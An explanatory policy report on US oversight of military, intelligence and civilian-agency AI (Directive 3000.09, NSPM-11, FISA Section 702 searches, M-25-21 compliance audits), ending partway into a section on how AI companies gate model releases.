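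The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and the department had cancelled or merged others. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not report a case where this had happened.

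Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports two changes that matter for autonomous weapons. The reorganisation abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. It also removed deputy directors whose rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's, had helped them in arguments with the services. A general can more easily ignore a junior official who points out that a test was too easy.

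In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 procurement efforts on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Its staff feared that the services could choose this route to avoid some realistic tests. An autonomous weapon on this route still needs both approvals, but the senior officials would more often judge it on evidence that only its own service had examined.

Outsiders have lost a source of evidence too. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the letter to Hegseth. A Senate committee wants to make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons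 Rules* (2026).

The Pentagon is also short of staff who could help make its AI principles testable. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a blog post about a GAO audit from October, says that the department's responsible AI division had filled 3 of its 10 posts in February. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan, 29 were still incomplete in April. GAO also found that the department counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether it was putting responsible AI into practice.

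Eisner (2026) covered the same audit for NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects GAO surveyed included target-recognition software. Officials had acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. This is the nearest thing to public evidence of non-compliance, but it concerns the general AI guidelines and does not show that any weapon broke Directive 3000.09. In theory, senior review should catch an autonomous weapon that disregards the AI principles.

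### More pressure for drones

While the test office was shrinking, Hegseth was pressing the services to move faster. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. He meant that troops are in more danger when they wait years for a weapon than when they receive one bought with fewer checks. That can be true, especially if the enemy already has large numbers of drones. The argument is less convincing for a weapon that might attack the wrong target, because the risk from skipping a check falls on troops and civilians.

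In October 2026 Hegseth issued an order to speed up defences against drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the task force in charge, who said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of recent counter-drone guidance, which *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes as an attempt to reform lengthy approval processes. This pressure probably affects ordinary testing and procurement more than senior review, because a supervised gun that defends a base against a sudden drone attack is already exempt from senior review.

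The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could matter more for senior review, because it would build and use drones for attack as well as defence. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a way to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo says the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

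The new command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09, but it would give autonomous weapons a four-star sponsor whose job is to field them quickly. The under secretaries who review those weapons answer to the secretary who created the command and made speed a priority. They could still refuse a bad design, but that would take more courage than it did when drone programmes were small and scattered.

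### The revision ordered in June 2026

In NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. That was a little over 60 working days, under two-thirds of what the Pentagon normally allows for a substantive change. Trump also ordered it to review the directive every year, whereas Pentagon directives normally come up for review once every ten years. CSIS notes that this is the first time the Pentagon has had to revise its autonomous weapons policy on a fixed cycle tied to advances in AI.

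There is a reasonable case for more frequent reviews. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new inventions can make an AI policy outdated within six months. But NSPM-11 also set out to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so the order to update the text was not neutral.

Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. In his letter, Gallego (2026) doubted that the department had analysed how a rushed revision could endanger American troops. He was particularly worried that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied soldiers, and that the host country might then restrict American bases or flights. Besides his question about friendly fire, he asked:

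- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries were seeking to exploit such incidents
- how it was balancing speed against the risk of enemy manipulation
- what safeguards protected civilians in host countries
- whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons stationed in or crossing their territory
- which staff were responsible for limiting and responding to civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone unit, had any.

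He asked for answers by 26 June and had not heard back when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. His questions did not cover how many weapons had gone through senior review or how many the officials had refused, although those figures would have helped show what the country stood to lose from a weaker directive.

Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that attack their own side. They have weaker reasons to worry about harm to foreign civilians, and a commander who is losing a battle may accept an unreliable weapon if there is nothing better. But if Horowitz is right about the military's motives, much of the caution that people credit to the directive would remain without it.

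No revised text was public on 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, so it is too early to say what the revision will change. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without publishing it, though it would still have to tell the defence committees. The exemptions and the waiver clause will deserve the closest reading in the new text, because the Pentagon could keep every item on the reviewers' checklist and still weaken the directive considerably by sending fewer weapons for review.

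## What limits did intelligence agencies set on their own AI, and did they last?

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it leaves out most intelligence work, such as sorting intercepted messages or deciding who belongs on a watch list. President Biden set limits on AI in that work on 24 October 2024, when he signed NSM-25 and the White House issued a companion framework. Trump rescinded both less than twenty months later. Some procedures survive in statute or in the intelligence agencies' own rules, but most of the specific bans have no equivalent in the new public text.

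### What the 2024 framework banned

NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed what the rules had to contain. The details came in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which applied to AI in national security systems, the government's computer systems for intelligence, military command and similar work. It banned agencies from deliberately using AI to:

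- profile, target or track people "based solely on their exercise of rights" that American law protects
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, disability or religion
- infer someone's emotional state from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
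- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The list is less strict than it looks. Two of the bans apply only to "unlawful" conduct, which is already illegal. Because of the word "solely", an agency could have tracked a protester if it had any other reason. The items on casualty estimates and intelligence analysis are conditions rather than bans, since an agency could go ahead once it had done the testing or added the warning. The framework probably added the most restraint where existing law was vague or absent, as with guessing someone's politics from their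 face.

### What agencies had to do before using risky AI

Agencies could use AI for many other sensitive tasks if they followed minimum practices for high-impact AI. The framework defined high-impact AI much as the civilian rules do, but added risks to national security and international norms. It presumed that AI was high-impact if it strongly influenced certain activities, including identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that could spread by itself. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern weapons.

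If an agency had wanted software to score visa applicants for links to a terrorist group, the framework would have allowed it as long as an officer made the final decision on the visa. The software would have been high-impact, because a bad score could keep someone out of the country. The agency would have had to show in writing that the software suited the task better than the alternatives, and give it up if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. It would also have had to assess the quality of the data, test the software in realistic conditions and check whether it performed worse for some ethnic groups. Where practicable, someone outside the development team would have evaluated it. The agency would have had to train its officers, guard against them trusting the score too much, and keep monitoring the software once it was in use. But the framework set no maximum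 error rate and no minimum time for an officer to spend on each file.

Agencies had extra duties when their AI affected the government's own staff, for example in hiring or medical diagnosis. They had to tell employees when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and give them a way to appeal where practicable.

Each agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for a particular system, but could not waive a ban. The permitted reasons were similar to those in the civilian rules, plus "exceptionally grave damage to national security". The officer first had to consult the agency's privacy officials or other relevant staff, then report the waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. A waiver expired after a year unless the officer renewed it. On paper, this waiver was much more tightly limited than the one in Directive 3000.09,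 which has no end date.

The main weakness was the reviewers' lack of independence. The chief AI officer had to promote AI within the agency and remove barriers to its use, but also oversaw compliance, granted waivers, and either chaired the agency's AI governance board or chose its chair. The framework named the chief AI officer as someone who might carry out the independent evaluation. Privacy officials could advise against a waiver, but the framework gave them no power to block one.

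Outsiders would have seen little of this. Every year agencies had to send the national security adviser a list of their high-impact uses and the risks of each, but they did not have to publish it. They did have to publish how many waivers they had granted and how many were still active. They also had to publish any categories of AI they added to the lists of banned and high-impact uses, although part of those additions could be classified. Nobody could sue to enforce the framework.

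### The intelligence agencies' own rules

The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The director of national intelligence coordinates them through an office known as ODNI, which published ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* in 2020. MeriTalk's *ODNI Released AI Principles Framework for IC* lists the six principles:

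- respect the law and act with integrity
- be transparent and accountable
- be objective and equitable
- keep development and use centred on people
- be secure and resilient
- draw on science and technology.

The principles describe general norms and do not change any existing law or policy. A longer ethics framework helps staff to apply them.

In August 2024 John Beieler, the intelligence agencies' AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that he was preparing a first directive on AI, meant to last no matter who was in charge. Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, signed the binding directive on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires each agency to audit its AI periodically and record its models in a shared registry. Agencies should tell recipients when AI has produced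 or substantially influenced intelligence, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Staff must be able to challenge and reject an AI system's recommendations, and they remain responsible for the result. If a system might reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data.

Directive 505 left two of the most sensitive questions to later guidance: when agencies may train AI on data that could contain Americans' personal information, and when they may use AI to analyse such data. Interim guidance on general-purpose AI models, which ODNI disclosed in November 2024, gives a partial answer. According to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*, the guidance emphasised that agencies may already collect, keep and share Americans' information for approved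 purposes. The guidance, the principles and the directive are public, but the model registry is for intelligence staff, and the directive does not require agencies to publish their waivers or lists of restricted uses.

Congress has written some of this into law. A statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires the director's AI policies to be consistent with the 2020 principles "or any successor guidance" and requires each agency to have a chief AI officer. In December 2025 Congress added a duty to set testing standards in proportion to risk, including standards for safety, fairness and lawfulness. A president alone cannot revoke these requirements. But the director can rewrite the principles, and the statute contains none of the framework's nine bans.

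### What NSPM-11 removed and added

NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), revoked NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. It probably did not revoke Directive 505, because Haines issued it under her own legal powers as director and Trump separately told intelligence agencies to update their policies. Directive 505 requires the intelligence agencies to build the framework's restrictions and minimum practices into their own risk rules, so until someone rewrote those rules, the agencies arguably still had to follow limits that the president had revoked.

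| Limit in the 2024 framework | Public text of NSPM-11 | What else may still require it |
|---|---|---|
| No profiling people for exercising their rights | No unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | The Constitution and surveillance law |
| No unlawful suppression of speech | No use of AI to censor free speech | The First Amendment |
| No unlawful discrimination | No direct equivalent; bans "ideological bias" | The Constitution, civil rights law and Directive 505 |
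| No inferring emotions, or traits from biometrics alone | Nothing specific | General privacy and discrimination law, in some cases |
| No untested AI for casualty estimates | A general duty to test AI | The law of armed conflict, in general terms |
| No final immigration decisions by AI | Nothing specific | Immigration law and due process, in some cases |
| No unlabelled intelligence analysis based solely on AI | Nothing specific | Directive 505's labelling rule |
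| A human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Nothing specific; commanders stay accountable | Separate nuclear weapons policy |
| Risk assessment and independent evaluation | Left to a later governance policy | Statutory testing standards, for intelligence agencies |
| Waiver reports and lists of high-impact uses | Left to the same policy | Directive 505, for intelligence agencies |

The Constitution protects some of the same interests as the bans did, but a ban on inferring religion from biometrics specifies what an analyst may not do. Under the Constitution alone, a court might have to decide whether the practice violated someone's rights, and that person would first have to find out that an agency had done it.

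The governance policy could restore many of the minimum practices. Trump gave OMB and a committee on national security systems until 3 September 2026 to issue it, and told them to match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as far as was "appropriate". But those rules have no list like the framework's nine bans, so matching them would not bring the bans back.

NSPM-11 also created a duty for agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. The yearly review of AI guidance was less of a change for the director of national intelligence, because the statute already required the director to review AI policies annually.

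Part of each president's policy is secret. NSM-25 had a classified annex that dealt with countering adversaries' use of AI, among other subjects. NSPM-11 called for one within 90 days, on unspecified "sensitive national security issues". An annex could contain stricter limits than the public text or exceptions to it, so a comparison of the published documents may make either policy look looser or stricter than it is.

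### Was the change as large as it looks?

The White House argued in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals used it with little regard for civil liberties. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, it also blamed NSM-25 for making the military dependent on single suppliers. A long list of assessments and evaluations takes time, and delay can do harm in intelligence work. But neither document names a system that the framework had delayed, and the framework allowed waivers when a practice would seriously obstruct an agency's critical operations.

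EPIC regretted the loss of the framework's concrete steps. It also criticised NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover noncitizens in the United States too. A memorandum cannot take those rights away, and NSPM-11 separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution, but the wording could still lead staff to take less care with noncitizens' data.

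Two former officials were more positive in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which contains their separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. Horowitz saw "more continuity than change", since both presidents wanted humans to remain accountable for what AI does, but he doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum required both speed and safeguards, but he noted that it leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use.

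Horowitz is right about the principles, but EPIC's point about procedures matters more for restraint. An agency that must obey the law and remain accountable can still decide what that means in practice. The framework required agencies to write down their reasoning and show it to someone else. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) found the civil liberties commitments in NSPM-11 unusually clear, but noted that no dedicated oversight or reporting supports them. Nguyen wants Congress to codify the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, but that would add little unless Congress also defined which uses of AI are unlawful.

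### Did agencies follow the framework?

Nobody outside the government can say whether agencies followed the minimum practices. Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to adopt them, three months after Trump took office, and he revoked them about thirteen months after that deadline. The practices were therefore due only under an administration that considered such rules a burden.

Neither the Pentagon nor ODNI appears to have published the yearly waiver totals that the framework required. There also seems to be no public count of high-impact systems and no public case of an agency changing or abandoning one because of the framework. Agencies may have complied fully in secret, or done very little while they waited for the repeal. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether the repeal changed what any intelligence agency did.

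### The FBI's searches for Americans

A different set of internal rules, on searching intercepted communications, is much better documented in public. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The collection also includes Americans' communications with those foreigners. The FBI can search its share of the data for an American's name, phone number or email address, and privacy advocates have long objected to its doing so without a warrant.

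The FBI's count of these searches fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2025. The figures below come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) and the edition for 2022. Each year runs from December to November, and repeated searches for the same term count once.

| Year ending November | Search terms | Main changes and events |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | A court orders the FBI to report its searches every quarter |
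| 2021 | 2,964,643 | One cyber investigation adds about 1.9 million searches; the FBI begins changing its systems |
| 2022 | 119,383 | New training, and extra approval for sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | The FBI must justify a search before running it |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law tightens the rules from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under that law |

Measuring from the 2021 peak exaggerates the fall, because most of that year's increase came from searches for possible victims of foreign hackers. But the 2022 figure was still 86% below 2020's. The numbers are also imperfect, because one person can account for several search terms, and every search in a batch counts if even one of them involves an American.

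The most important internal change was probably to a software setting. Before mid-2021, an agent who searched several FBI databases at once would search the Section 702 data by default, sometimes without realising it. The FBI changed this so that agents had to choose to include the data, and it began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. ODNI reported that the average monthly number of searches dropped substantially after these changes, almost three years before Congress tightened the law. The drop is a gain for privacy, but part of it must have come from searches that agents never meant to run, so it doesn't show that the FBI gave up searches it wanted.

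The FBI made these changes under the oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. As part of approving the programme, the court reviews the agencies' rules for collecting, keeping and searching the data. The agencies must report every violation they identify, and the court can order them to fix it. The court ordered the quarterly counts in November 2020, seven months before the first change to the FBI's systems. In February 2025 it rejected a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans clearly enough. It approved the plan in April, after the government rewrote the rules.

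Congress put pressure on the FBI too, because Section 702 expires unless lawmakers renew it. The Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) described how anger over improper searches had united some of Trump's Republican supporters with Democrats, and how the law nearly lapsed in 2024. The FBI therefore had a strong reason to show that it could control itself. CyberScoop's *FBI queries for Americans’ digital data drops* noted that the lower 2022 figure could help officials argue that the FBI had curbed the abuses.

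In April 2024 Congress renewed the law for two years, codified several of the FBI's changes and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI's count then fell by another 90%, which ODNI attributed largely to technical and policy controls and to individual staff being careful about the new rules. The statute was at least partly responsible for that fall, but a legal requirement had not been enough to make the FBI comply before. EPIC's *New ODNI National Security Transparency Report Reveals Steady Increase* says the FBI had never complied with an earlier legal duty to get a court order for certain searches.

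The court, Congress and the FBI's own managers all pressed for the same change, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. The internal rules did change what agents did, but they had outside support that the AI framework lacked. No court approved agencies' AI rules each year, and no agency would have lost its AI if Congress failed to renew a law.

The threat of expiry has proved weaker than it looked. After two short extensions in April 2026, Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since Congress enacted it in 2008. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reported that talks had collapsed over Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, so improper searches were not the immediate cause. Collection continued after the lapse. The court had renewed its approval on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy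 institute, explained that this keeps the programme running until March 2027. Companies that refuse to hand over data risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026).

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA. Two senior Democrats wanted to restore it before newly elected members took their seats, Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The main disagreement is whether the government should need a warrant to search for Americans' communications (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The FBI's internal rules have never required a warrant for these searches.

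## Do civilian agencies follow their rules for high-impact AI?

Some civilian agencies follow their rules for high-impact AI, at least on paper, but several missed the deadline of 3 April 2026 and others relabelled systems so that the rules no longer applied. Civilian agencies must publish inventories of the AI they use, so the public can see more of their compliance than it can in intelligence work, which has separate rules. Much of the trouble comes from the early decision about whether a system counts as high-impact.

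### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects on, for example, someone's privacy, health or access to credit. Vought also listed fifteen kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, detecting fraud against government services and deciding whom to hire. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision.

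Agencies had 365 days to adopt seven minimum practices for each high-impact system:

- test it before deployment, in ways that reflect real-world results
- complete an impact assessment, including an independent review
- monitor it for poor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
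- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If a system doesn't meet a required practice, the agency must safely stop using it unless the chief AI officer waives that practice. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them, and the agency lets people opt out where possible. Agencies must still apply the practices to pilots where practicable.

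Most of this came from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Biden-era memorandum M-24-10. It also required agencies to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and to let them choose a human instead where practicable. Agencies had to consult affected communities and check for unfair differences between groups. M-25-21 dropped these as separate duties, although an impact assessment must still cover plans to reduce unlawful discrimination.

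Under M-24-10, OMB could also give an agency more time to comply. It granted year-long extensions for 206 uses after agencies reported trouble with independent evaluations and impact assessments, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions.

The list of uses presumed to be risky also became weaker. Under M-24-10, AI was presumed risky if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of a listed activity. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for a decision, which is the main thing an agency would dispute. An official can therefore argue that the AI is not a principal basis either to avoid the presumption or to rebut it.

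### A licence plate tool at ICE

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has a tool called License Plate Capture and Analysis. DHS classified the tool as high-impact. The closest item on OMB's list is police tracking of private vehicles over time in public spaces.

ICE therefore had to test the tool, for instance by measuring how often it misread a plate, and assess how it would affect drivers' privacy. Someone outside the development team had to review that assessment before an official signed to accept the risk. ICE also had to train the agents who used the tool and, when appropriate, give drivers a way to challenge mistakes. DHS says the tool became operational in September 2025. According to Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, the inventory that DHS published in January 2026 listed every safeguard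 field for the tool as "in-progress".

By 3 April, ICE had to finish the work, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool. DHS published nothing new until July, when it moved the tool back to the pilot stage and deleted all the safeguard fields. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS gave no justification for the change. Pilots of limited duration are exempt from most of the requirements, but it is hard to see how a tool that had been operational for ten months would qualify. ICE may have cut back its use of the tool or changed only the label.

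ICE retired another system, the "Hurricane Score", at some point between January and July 2026. It had used the score since February 2019 to rate noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. The timing fits the deadline, but Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, guessed that ICE dropped the score because it hadn't helped as intended, in which case the rule may have made no difference.

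### What the inventories contain

OMB combines the agencies' inventories into one list that excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register, provide most of the main figures for 2025. The information about the waiver comes from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies in April 2026.

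| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Uses listed | 3,611, from 41 agencies |
| Classed as high-impact | 445, or 12% |
| Presumed high-impact, but the agency decided otherwise | 110 |
| Waivers | One described, for a system not classed as high-impact |
| Extensions | No procedure under M-25-21; 206 uses under M-24-10 |
| Retired for any reason | About 9% of uses |
| Retired for non-compliance | No published total |

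The high-impact share was about 16% in 2024, under the older categories. Part of the fall since then is due to NASA, whose inventory grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Only one of NASA's uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found that roughly seven in ten agencies had entered nothing about each of the main safeguards, and it counted only 16 systems with an appeal process. A blank entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing, and some agencies filled in their entries later. Most agencies also said nothing about waivers, although M-25-21 requires an agency with no active waivers to say so publicly.

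The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) offers the best evidence that the deadline had an effect. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, but did not say how many there were.

NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had deployed one high-impact system that did not yet meet all the requirements, so the agency should have stopped using it or obtained a waiver. Like DHS, the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had published no update and did not respond to FedScoop.

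The Energy Department had the only waiver. It waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. The lack of other waivers could mean that agencies are complying, or that they have easier ways to avoid the requirements. A waiver means yearly paperwork for the chief AI officer, whereas a lower-ranking official can decide that a system is not high-impact.

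### What the auditors found

Auditors can ask for documents that the public never sees. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general, an internal watchdog, picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested they were high-impact and asked for the records behind their classification. The department had not performed or documented the required reviews, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). This shows that the department had no working classification procedure, though eight hand-picked cases can't establish how many of its systems are misclassified.

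The same inspectors examined all 82 operational uses in the 2024 inventory and found that 73 had gone into operation without the security authorisation the department's own rules require. They could not confirm that the inventory was complete, because it relied on staff reporting their own projects once a year. The department missed the April deadline for the minimum practices, and USDA OIG faulted it for putting adoption ahead of controls. Officials agreed to use OMB's impact assessment template for every AI use.

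GAO reviewed documents and interviewed officials to check for entries missing from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) AI inventory. *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) counted 126 active uses in June 2025. The public could not see 65 of them, because they were too sensitive or were exempt research. Several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases were missing from the inventory altogether. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency.

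The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them and had not convened its AI governance board. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a dispute over a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop links the pilot to a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data analysis company. The pilot was not in the inventory, and managers said it was not high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and had the better argument, since fraud detection is on OMB's list. The managers could reply that any action would be based on an investigator's findings, not on the flag. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

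The VA did well on paperwork for the AI systems it had labelled high-impact, but in June 2026 its inspector general found that health staff were also using AI chat tools in patient care. The inspector general thought that VA leaders had failed to recognise this use as high-impact. FedScoop quotes the inspector general as saying that an "emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation influenced oversight decisions". M-25-21 itself asks agencies to cut bureaucracy, so the leaders were following one part of the memorandum at the expense of another.

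These audits cannot establish a compliance rate for the whole government, because they cover only four agencies and auditors tend to look where they expect problems. But in three of the four, the failure came before any testing or assessment, when the agency should have decided whether the AI was high-impact.

### Who decides what is high-impact?

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that most AI for evaluating job applicants is not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently checks the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it.

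Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. He said an AI summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job, even when a person makes the final choice. OPM's argument works if the official examines each application, but an official with 500 applications and a ranked list may read only the top twenty. Training and monitoring would help show whether the review is genuine, but under OPM's reading agencies don't have to provide them, because they have already assumed the review is genuine.

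Some relabelling is reasonable. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the EPA removed it from a records management system. Ordinary office software like this is seldom used to make decisions about people. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making. Agencies would find her test harder to evade, but it would also cover many trivial tools, such as a search engine an official uses to find a file.

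In the present system's defence, the inventories help outsiders challenge a label. Reporters and advocates compared two versions of the DHS inventory and noticed that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers. The agency had deleted the tool's safeguard entries and given no reason, although M-25-21 generally requires a public summary of each such decision. DHS also moved an airport screening tool up to high-impact, which Bowman took as a sign that reclassification can work.

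But outsiders can challenge only what an agency lists, and the SBA did not list its fraud pilot, nor did the IRS list its criminal-case tools. ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews had been running for about a year before DHS's inventory showed it as deployed. Even when outsiders spot a doubtful label, they cannot make the agency change it.

### Which parts are law?

Congress made the inventories a statutory requirement in December 2022, two years after a presidential order created them. The AI in Government Act of 2020, the statute behind OMB's memorandum, also requires agencies to publish, every two years until 2036, plans for following the memorandum. The current definition of high-impact AI, the seven practices, the April deadline and the waiver rules are OMB's own policy.

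Not every agency has complied with the statutory duty to publish an inventory of its AI uses. The SBA published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. In May 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would require the SBA to report to Congress on its AI every year.

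## How do AI companies decide whether a model is safe to release?

Leading AI companies test a new model against danger levels they set themselves, add safeguards if it reaches one, and have a few senior people approve the release. Each company sets out the rules for this in its safety framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer decide. At OpenAI, the leadership decides on the advice of an internal group, and at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, internal councils decide.

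### The common design

The frameworks share five steps:

1. Name a severe harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon.
2. Set a capability threshold, for example that the model could significantly help someone with a science degree to make such a weapon.
3. Test whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If it has, or might have, apply safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model.
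5. Have named people review the evidence and approve or refuse the release.

Testing is the hardest step, because a threshold describes what people could do with a model in the real world, and nobody can safely test that directly. Companies use substitutes, such as exam questions or trials in which volunteers plan harmless laboratory work. If a model does badly on these, the company can rule out the danger fairly confidently. A model that does well might still be of little use to a real attacker, so the company has to judge how dangerous it is. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

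### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. It sets four thresholds and, for each, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks every leading company should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
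|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: the model could significantly help people with basic technical training | Keep its current protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
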